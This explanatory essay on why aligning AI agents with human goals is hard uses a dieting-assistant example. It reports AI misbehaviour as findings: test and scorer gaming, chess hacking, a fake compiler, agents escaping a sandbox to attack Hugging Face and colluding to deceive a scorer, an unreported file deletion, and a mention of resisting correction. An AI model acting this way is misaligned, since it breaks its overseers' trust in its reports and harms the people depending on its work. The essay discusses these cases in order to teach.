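# Why aligning AI agents with human goals is hard, and whether their goals can change as people do

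## What does it mean for an AI agent to share human goals?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on the goals, preferences or values of the people they serve. Most of its work concerns *agents*, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal. A thermostat is a very simple agent, while a language model that books travel, or writes and tests software on its own, is far more capable. As people stop checking each step such a system takes, it matters more whether the system is pursuing the goal they had in mind.

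McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the literature uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The terms are worth distinguishing. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason for it. A *value* is something a person considers important and uses to judge options, including their own wants. For example, someone who values health can prefer crisps to an apple and regret that preference.

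### How a goal becomes a number

Two people share a goal, roughly, when they both want the same thing. Sharing a goal needs a more mechanical definition when one party is an AI agent. Suppose Ana lets a software assistant manage her diet. It can read her shopping history and fitness watch data, suggest recipes, and order food.

The *state* is the information that bears on the agent's next decision, such as the hour, the contents of the fridge and what Ana has eaten today. An *action* is anything the agent can do next, such as ordering lentils or proposing an omelette. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Part of a policy could be written as "If it is past six and Ana has not eaten, propose something from the fridge", but a modern agent's policy is usually a neural network that gives every available action a probability.

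The *reward function* expresses the goal by giving each action or outcome a number. Training, called *reinforcement learning*, then adjusts the policy to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds of trial and error, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because that earns more.

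Ana's assistant might earn 1 for each day on which she eats no more than 1,800 calories and 0 for each day on which she eats more. The assistant tries to maximize its total reward over time, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as the expected sum r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + … Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose β is 0.9 and the assistant looks three days ahead. If it allows Ana only a snack tonight, she stays within the limit today but overeats on the next two days, for a total of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If it serves a proper dinner, she exceeds the limit today but keeps to it on the next two days, for a total of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The best policy is therefore to serve the dinner, even though doing so earns nothing today.

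In chess, the reward function is obvious: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Eating well has no equally obvious reward function. A reward based only on calories leaves out taste, vitamins and evenings out with friends, so an agent trained on it has no reason to protect them.

### Inferring the goal from people

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) identifies two broad ways to supply a reward function. Designers can specify it in advance, or the agent can learn it from examples of human behaviour or from human feedback. The second way is *value learning*, a term for any method in which an agent uses evidence to infer what people want or value, instead of receiving a fixed goal.

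One such method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the inverse problem, which starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In a common version, designers list features that might matter to Ana, such as price, salt, taste and cooking time, and treat her reward function as a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The algorithm guesses the weights, computes how a shopper with that reward function would tend to shop, and compares the result with Ana's real purchases. If the imaginary shopper buys more ready meals than Ana does, the algorithm lowers the weight on saving time. It repeats this process until the two shoppers' purchases match on average. Rawat and Rust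 report that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Because the method yields a reward function and not just a copy of past choices, an agent can use that function where it has no record of what Ana does, such as in a foreign supermarket. However, many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

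*Learning from human feedback* suits tasks that people can judge but cannot demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They used the answers to train a second neural network, the reward model, to score each clip. If two clips score A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)). A lead of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring clip 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. The agent trains to raise its predicted score, which produces new clips for people to compare. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an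 hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ana would be shown two menus and asked which she preferred.

Developers of language models adopted this method. Lambert describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The last step usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model optimized too strongly for its score will end up exploiting its errors. By 2026 this was one of several training stages. Developers also make heavy use of rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, but a program can't verify what Ana should have for dinner in the same way.

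### Six possible targets

These methods also do not settle what the agent should infer. Gabriel distinguishes six things an agent could align with, and they lead to different actions once a case has some detail.

Ana has high blood pressure. She has told the assistant to keep her under 1,800 calories a day because she wants to eat more healthily before her next check-up. This evening she has come home hungry from a long run, having already eaten 1,700 calories. She nearly always orders a pepperoni pizza on evenings like this. She believes that tinned vegetable soup is a healthy dinner and doesn't know how much salt it contains. She likes a glass of wine with her food and would still want it if she knew exactly what it did to her blood pressure. A good dietitian would give her grilled fish and no wine. Ana also thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food, though she does not always live up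 to this.

| Target | What the agent does | Tonight's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Ana told it to do | A 100-calorie snack |
| Expressed intentions | What Ana meant by telling it | A full meal of tinned soup and bread |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Pepperoni pizza |
| Informed preferences or desires | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Low-salt soup, bread and a glass of wine |
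| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Grilled fish, no wine |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as Ana or her society defines this | Bean stew |

The last row uses "values" in the moral sense. Ana may also value good cooking, which is a value in the broader sense defined earlier but has little to do with morality.

Each target has a problem. An agent that follows Ana's instructions to the letter sends her to bed hungry, which she never intended. Following her intentions fixes that, but people can intend things that are mistaken or harmful. An agent can observe revealed preferences, but a choice may rest on false information. Gabriel adds that preferences adapt to circumstances, so people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. An agent that infers their wants from their choices would take those lowered hopes at face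 value. Correcting for ignorance helps with the salt but not the wine, since a well-informed person can still want something harmful. It also requires the agent to work out what a hypothetical, better-informed Ana would want, and nobody can observe her.

An agent that acts on Ana's interests deals better with self-harm, but her interests don't determine what she is entitled to. Taking a neighbour's dinner might be in her interest, for example. An agent that acts on moral values can consider what she is entitled to, as well as the animals, but this requires choosing whose morality it follows. Gabriel favours principles that respond to both interests and values, though the two can conflict even over a single meal, as with the fish and the bean stew.

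### The technical, moral and social parts

The technical part of alignment is building an agent that reliably pursues whatever target its designers have chosen. It includes writing or learning the reward function, training the policy, and making sure the agent behaves as intended in situations its training did not cover.

The moral part, which Gabriel calls normative, is deciding which target and which values are right. One such question is whether the assistant may refuse when an adult asks it to order a pizza, and we couldn't settle that even with a perfect record of everything Ana has ever eaten.

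The social part is that an agent's choices affect many people, who disagree, and someone has to decide how to weigh their views. Ana's assistant also affects her partner, who eats from the same fridge, and the supermarket that provides the assistant, which may earn more from some foods than others. McKinlay and colleagues found that most papers in their review considered alignment between only two parties, even though different ways of combining people's values are likely to favour different people.

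### Learn, adopt, retain

In *Friendly AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) divides the work differently, by what has to happen inside the machine. The AI must learn our goals, adopt them and retain them. Tegmark was writing about a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but the three tasks also apply to less capable agents.

To learn people's goals, an AI has to work out why they do things, not just record what they say or do. A passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible does not want to arrive covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters, but would never think to say so. Actions are ambiguous too. An AI that saw a firefighter run into a burning building and carry out a baby might conclude that she values the child's life above her own safety. If it had seen nothing else of firefighters, fires or babies, it might just as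 easily conclude that she ran in because she was cold. Tegmark explains that inverse reinforcement learning relies on seeing many decisions. People make them all the time, and enough of them, in enough different situations, should rule out the implausible explanations.

An agent can understand a goal without adopting it, because an accurate model of what someone wants can serve other ends. Voters often know what a politician they dislike wants. A supermarket's assistant could predict Ana's cravings to the hour and use the predictions to sell her more crisps. Tegmark adds that timing is a problem for very capable systems. An early version may be too limited to understand human goals, a later one may be powerful enough to stop anyone from replacing the goals it already has, and the time between the two could be short. Some researchers therefore work on *corrigibility*, which means that an agent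 does not resist when people shut it down or change its goals.

The third task is to make the goals last while the agent becomes more capable. Tegmark is not convinced by the argument, which he traces to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that this happens by itself. The argument is that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it still has that goal tomorrow, so a capable agent will protect its goal, whatever it is. Tegmark objects that a better understanding of the world can show that a goal rests on a mistake. Suppose that designers tell an AI to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven, and the AI later establishes that there are no souls. The goal then no longer refers to anything, and it does not determine what the AI should do instead. Tegmark also points out that people drop their childhood goals as they grow up. This is weak evidence about machines, which do not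 grow up as children do, but the example of the souls does not depend on it.

People, like machines, can outgrow their goals. Tegmark puts off asking what "our goals" means, so "retain" could mean keeping the goals people first gave the machine or following their goals as they change. Suppose that after two years Ana's blood pressure is normal, she is training for a marathon, and she cares more about cooking for her friends than about calories. An assistant that still holds her to 1,800 calories a day has retained the goal she gave it but is no longer following her current goals.

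McKinlay and colleagues call such change *value dynamism*. Their example is a social media user who at first wants entertainment, which a well-aligned recommendation system provides, but later decides to put mental health first. If the system doesn't change too, it becomes misaligned. Societies also change over decades or centuries. Men once fought duels over their honour, for example, but people who still care about honour now express it differently. McKinlay and colleagues therefore define alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents that needs regular reassessment, although they don't specify how often.

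Reassessing Ana's tastes is hard because the assistant helped shape them. She has spent two years eating what it suggested, and she now likes some foods because of those suggestions. If the assistant updates itself to follow her new preferences, it is partly following its own earlier choices.

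## Why not simply write the goal down?

Inferring Ana's goals from her behaviour is uncertain, especially once the assistant has begun to influence that behaviour. Ana or the supermarket's engineers could instead try to list everything that matters about dinner and give each item a number, but such a list almost always leaves out something its author cares about. Even if Ana adds taste and vitamins to her calorie limit, the list will still omit her partner's nut allergy, the delivery charge and the spinach about to go off in the fridge.

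### The comparison with contracts

Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to the contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but in practice nobody can write one. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out conditions that both sides assume. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

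Contracts have gaps because people can't think of every circumstance, working out the unlikely ones isn't worth the effort, and courts can't check some things that matter. Engineers who design rewards face the same limits. For example, they may know that a self-driving car should be considerate to other drivers but not know how to turn that into a number. Some gaps in contracts are deliberate because both sides expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, much as engineers plan to revise a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

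People still manage with short contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how with the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When a vase of water is later placed in its path, the robot knocks the vase over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A worker on the same terms would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage, dismiss her or warn others about her, and she would probably feel guilty. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*. They come from law and custom, and both sides count on them when they sign.

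An optimiser, a program that searches for whatever scores highest, does not supply implied terms by itself. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out another difference from employment. A worker has her own interests, which may conflict with her employer's, whereas a machine starts with none, so a conflict can arise simply because its designers could not specify the objective completely.

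Adding a rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred to those patients, they may care about it a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all of a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building agents that can consult the norms around them, as the worker does.

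### Effort goes where the measure is

An incomplete measure can also draw effort away from whatever it omits. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by their pupils' test scores, because teachers paid by scores spend less time teaching creative problem-solving and more on test practice.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, a task has several dimensions of quality, the agent has limited effort to divide among them, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the agent's behaviour.

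Suppose Ana cares equally about low salt, which the evaluation measures, and taste, which it does not. The assistant has 100 units of effort, and the quality it achieves on each is the square root of the effort it spends. An even split is best for Ana and gives her √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Let λ be 0.5 and let the evaluation give salt a weight of 1. The assistant then acts as if salt had a weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and taste a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Its best split under those weights is 80 units for salt and 20 for taste, which gives Ana about 13.4. If λ is 0.9, the split is about 99 to 1 and Ana gets about 11.

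Wang and Huang prove that some loss is inevitable whenever λ is above 0 and the evaluation leaves anything out. The proof does not establish how large the loss is, and the example shows that it shrinks as λ falls. They also argue that adding tools makes matters worse, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that someone would have to check. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so the share that evaluators can cover falls unless their budget grows as fast. Here they count the unchecked dimensions without weighing them by importance, and many may matter very little.

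### Goodhart's law

A rough measure often still leads to a good choice, but *Goodhart's law* describes cases in which it stops doing so. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later stated the law more generally, saying that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target.

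Suppose the assistant earns one point for each calorie Ana's dinner is under 1,000. The last column below shows how well the dinner serves her. That is the true aim, but the assistant can't see it.

| Dinner | Calories | Assistant's score | True value to Ana (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni pizza | 1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Lasagne | 800 | 200 | 4 |
| Curry with rice | 700 | 300 | 5 |
| Grilled fish with potatoes | 500 | 500 | 8 |
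| Clear vegetable soup | 200 | 800 | 4 |
| Stock cube in hot water | 10 | 990 | 0 |

The first four are Ana's usual dinners. Among them, the score tracks the true value almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, and an assistant limited to them correctly serves the fish. If it can also search a recipe website, it finds the soup, which scores higher but serves her half as well. If it can combine any ingredients in the shop, it finds the stock cube. Each wider search raises the score but leaves Ana worse off. The score worked on her usual dinners because they were all proper meals, and among proper meals, fewer calories generally meant a healthier one. But nothing in the score required the assistant to choose a proper meal.

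So a correlation among past dinners is weak evidence about the dinners an optimiser will find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends testing a measure under the kind of search it will guide, and cautions that not every measure becomes harmful when an agent pursues it.

The stock cube illustrates only one way for a measure to fail. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose classification *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises, distinguish four:

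- **Extremal:** the relation between measure and aim breaks down far outside the usual range, as with the stock cube.
- **Regressional:** picking the top score also picks errors in the measure. The dinner with the fewest calories on its label is more likely than most to have a label that understates them.
- **Causal:** the measure accompanies the aim without producing it. If Ana buys more vegetables in the weeks when she has time to cook, ordering more vegetables will not give her more time.
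- **Adversarial:** someone else exploits the measure. A manufacturer could halve the stated portion size to climb the assistant's ranking.

Whether searching harder helps or harms depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. If large errors are much rarer than excellent dinners, most of the top-scoring dinners will still be excellent. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as large errors become more common, searching harder becomes useless and then harmful.

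Learning the measure from people does not remove the problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimised an agent more and more strongly against a learned model of human judgement. The predicted score kept rising, while the true quality peaked and then fell. The experiment measured "true quality" with a second, fixed model that stood in for people, so it does not show how large the effect would be with real users.

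*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) calls a measure unhackable if raising the expected score can never lower the expected true reward. It shows mathematically that when the agent may choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random, a measure can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward gives everything the same number. Useful unhackable measures can exist when the set of policies is finite, like Ana's four usual dinners, but an agent that can only pick from a short list is much less useful.

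### A boat that never finished the race

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early and well-known case. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

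The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explained that rewarding the targets had changed which policy was best. The agent found that policy, so the training had not failed.

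### How often agents cheat now

Today's agents still sometimes cheat, even though they are built on language models that have a concept of a race, which the CoastRunners agent lacked. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. A game that cannot be won fairly encourages cheating, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work.

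Coding agents can produce more code than anyone has time to read, so developers rely on automated tests to judge it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data-reading program of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked whether those features worked together, as the written specification required.

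Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap averaged 43 to 48 percentage points. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. More capable models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably help. A gap means that the visible score overstated the quality of the work, but it does not separate cheating from poor engineering. One agent plainly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests. Others wrote features that worked alone but failed together, as inexperienced programmers also do.

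Other benchmarks measure how often agents take shortcuts. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents attempted an exploit in 13.8 per cent of 1,300 very long coding runs and submitted work containing an exploit in 10.2 per cent. Among models with 200 runs each, the submission rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's defences caught every exploit the audit identified, so none of those earned a reward, but the audit could miss exploits that left no trace. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents tasks that require tools, found exploit rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent.

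In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test runs each agent through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which it cheated. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, the testers repeat each variant five times, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

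| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates have large margins of error. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Results also depend on the test. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of twenty tasks and found attempts to cheat on all but two. It concluded from separate results for Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. Gray Swan later found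 a rate of 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which suggests that this conclusion was premature.

### Don't language models understand what people mean?

Literal-minded failures may not be entirely in the past, but language models now fill in many of the implied terms in everyday requests. They have learned from an enormous amount of text how people expect each other to behave. The robot with the boxes had no such knowledge about vases. A current model asked for a healthy dinner would be unlikely to suggest a stock cube. The lowest rates in Gray Swan's table show that an agent can usually respect implied terms even when a shortcut is available.

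Knowing an implied term is different from acting on it, however. A reward that a program can check, such as one for passing tests, favours any method that passes. A model can learn what people mean and also learn that shortcuts pay. (An agent may also depart from a goal it understands for reasons unrelated to a faulty measure.)

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this in security exercises in which models had to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did so about as often overall as less capable ones. In some cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. When AISI asked models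 afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which would again be a gap in the specification.

One of these exercises was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in another security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

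Agents can also pick up the wrong norms from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no record of others' work, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Human workers fill the gaps in a contract by looking at what those around them do and accept, and these agents seem to have done something similar with bad examples.

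Developers can forbid specific shortcuts, and some give their models long written rules that they revise over time. But a list of forbidden shortcuts is itself an incomplete contract, because it leaves some out. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants detectable shortcuts in programming tasks to test whether warnings also prevent shortcuts they do not mention.

In everyday use, people probably complain more often about overeager agents than about agents that cheat on tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 6.0 per cent as reward hacking, 17.2 per cent as destructive actions and 43.4 per cent as overeagerness, with some incidents in several categories. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an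 agent that behaved well, so these figures are shares of complaints, not failure rates.

One of Gray Swan's scenarios resembles the more destructive complaints. An agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The failure is similar to the robot's with the vase, but a language model, unlike the robot, can explain why one shouldn't delete a colleague's files.

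## Can an agent work out what people want from what they do and say?

Because nobody can write down everything that matters, an agent has to infer the rest from what people do and say. This evidence is hard to interpret because people often fail to do what they want. Suppose the canteen at Ana's office offers cake and fruit every day, and she always takes the cake. She may love cake, or she may want the fruit and give in every time. An assistant that guesses wrong will either nag her about a choice she is happy with or encourage a habit she is trying to break.

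### Many explanations for one slice of cake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to work out what they want. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour, including the person's biases, forgetfulness and weak will. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer can learn π but has to work out both p and R from it, which is like trying to find two numbers from their product alone.

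The first three explanations below are Armstrong and Mindermann's, applied to Ana's lunch. The fourth is one that her friends might give.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What would help Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing, as she wants nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Bringing her cake |
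| Anti-greedy | Takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Keeping cake away from her |
| Weak-willed | Seeks reward but overrates whatever looks tempting | 1 | 2 | Making fruit easier to choose |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three *degenerate* because the same recipes fit any behaviour. The greedy one gives a point to whatever the person does in each situation. That sounds sensible for cake, but it also implies that if Ana trips on the stairs, she wanted to.

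More data does not help, because all four explanations can predict the same behaviour. The assistant could record ten years of lunches, or move the cake to the far end of the canteen to see whether Ana walked there. If she did, the indifferent planner would include the walk, the greedy reward function would give it a point, and the anti-greedy one would take a point away. The ambiguity remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is more than any real agent could learn. Asking Ana does not remove it either, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone has to decide whether she is being frank, polite or mistaken about herself.

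Tegmark's hope that enough decisions would rule out odd explanations is reasonable only if the observer already knows roughly how people turn goals into actions, which is called their planner. If the planner is known, some ambiguity remains, but much of it is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then fixes the reward function except for *shaping*, which means adding rewards that cancel out over time. An example is a bonus for walking into the kitchen and a matching penalty for being there. Ana's total would shift by the same amount whatever she did, so she would behave as before. An unknown planner is a much worse problem, because every reward function remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an agent then does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

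This matters if the agent is supposed to do better than Ana rather than only imitate her, since her policy is enough for imitation. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* uses "ambitious value learning" to mean trying to learn, from behaviour, a function that captures what people care about, so that an AI could achieve more of it than they manage themselves. To improve on Ana's choices, the agent has to know which of them are mistakes.

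### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. It should presumably rule out the idea that Ana hates cake and always picks what she hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for her policy alone. The degenerate explanations are barely longer than that program. The indifferent one is her policy plus an instruction to ignore the rewards. The weak-willed explanation also has to specify how strongly cake tempts her, and whether it tempts her more when she is tired. Real biases have many such details. In one experiment they describe, irrelevant digits from people's social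 security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any explanation, and have the planner seek low rewards wherever it used to seek high ones, the behaviour stays the same. The new explanation is almost as simple, because its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

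The results about degenerate and reversed explanations hold for any reasonable programming language, although one could invent a strange language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex than degenerate ones, which they support with examples but do not prove. Even without this conjecture, a preference for simplicity fails because it doesn't determine whether Ana likes cake or hates it.

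Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that people rarely pursue the opposite of what they want. Another might be that what Ana says about her diet when she is calm on Sunday is better evidence of what she wants than what she grabs when she is hungry on Thursday. The agent cannot get these assumptions from observation, because they determine how it interprets what it observes. They compare this with the philosopher David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

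A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* proposes that an AI should start with what people say about how they want their lives to go. Someone replies that this assumes people make no mistakes in such statements, which is better than most assumptions but may still be wrong. The commenter agrees, and admits to almost certainly being mistaken about how they want their own life to go.

Observing a person's reasoning as well as their behavior might help an agent work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. She makes the same move either way, but an observer who could read her reasoning could tell which she wanted. The observer would still need a way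 to interpret each part of that reasoning, because its meaning is not marked in the brain.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose an assumption and hope it is close enough. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose the better option and that their mistakes are random. Ana's mistakes, however, consistently favour cake. Suppose fruit is worth one point more to her than cake, but seeing cake adds three points to its appeal when she chooses. Cake then leads by two points, and under the formula commonly used for noisy choices she takes it 88 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes random mistakes will wrongly infer that cake is worth two points more to her than fruit, and observing more of her lunches will only make it more confident in that estimate.

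*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows mathematically that a very mild error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

One response is to study people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards, then training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. For example, researchers could ask a hundred people to choose the healthiest lunch they can, and see what people choose when they are trying to eat healthily, including their mistakes. This replaces a guess about human error with data, but it also assumes that people make the same kinds of error when nobody has set them a task.

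### People manage it, so why not language models?

People constantly work out one another's goals, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others think and want *theory of mind*, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes it as a foundation of human cooperation. A common formal model of it is *inverse planning*, which means working out which goals and beliefs would make a person's actions likely. If a colleague sees Ana walk to the fruit stall, find it closed and come back with cake, he concludes that she wanted fruit and thought the stall was open. He assumes that she acts sensibly on what she believes.

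Language models may learn the same assumptions from text. Novels, advice columns and dieting forums are full of people explaining each other's behaviour, and a model that learns to predict this text also learns that a dieter who eats cake will probably regret it. This is consistent with the theorem, because the text contains people's judgements about behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, and a developer who relies on it is assuming that those judgements are mostly right. The judgements also vary, as in a study cited by Armstrong and Mindermann in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions.

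*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models could generally uncover unstated preferences through conversation, but success varied a lot between tasks. *MyPCBench* (2026) tested whether agents could infer a user's unstated rules from data on the user's computer, with questions such as "what do I usually tip?" Anthropic's Opus model answered 82 per cent of these perfectly and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 45 per cent, although there were only 11 such tasks.

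Agents do worse when people leave things out of their requests. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that operate a web browser for a user, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Another language model played 44 users, who put 74 tasks into their own words. On average, agents met 69 per cent of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44 per cent when given the users' versions. They met 50 per cent for users who were experts in the subject and 40 per cent for retired people.

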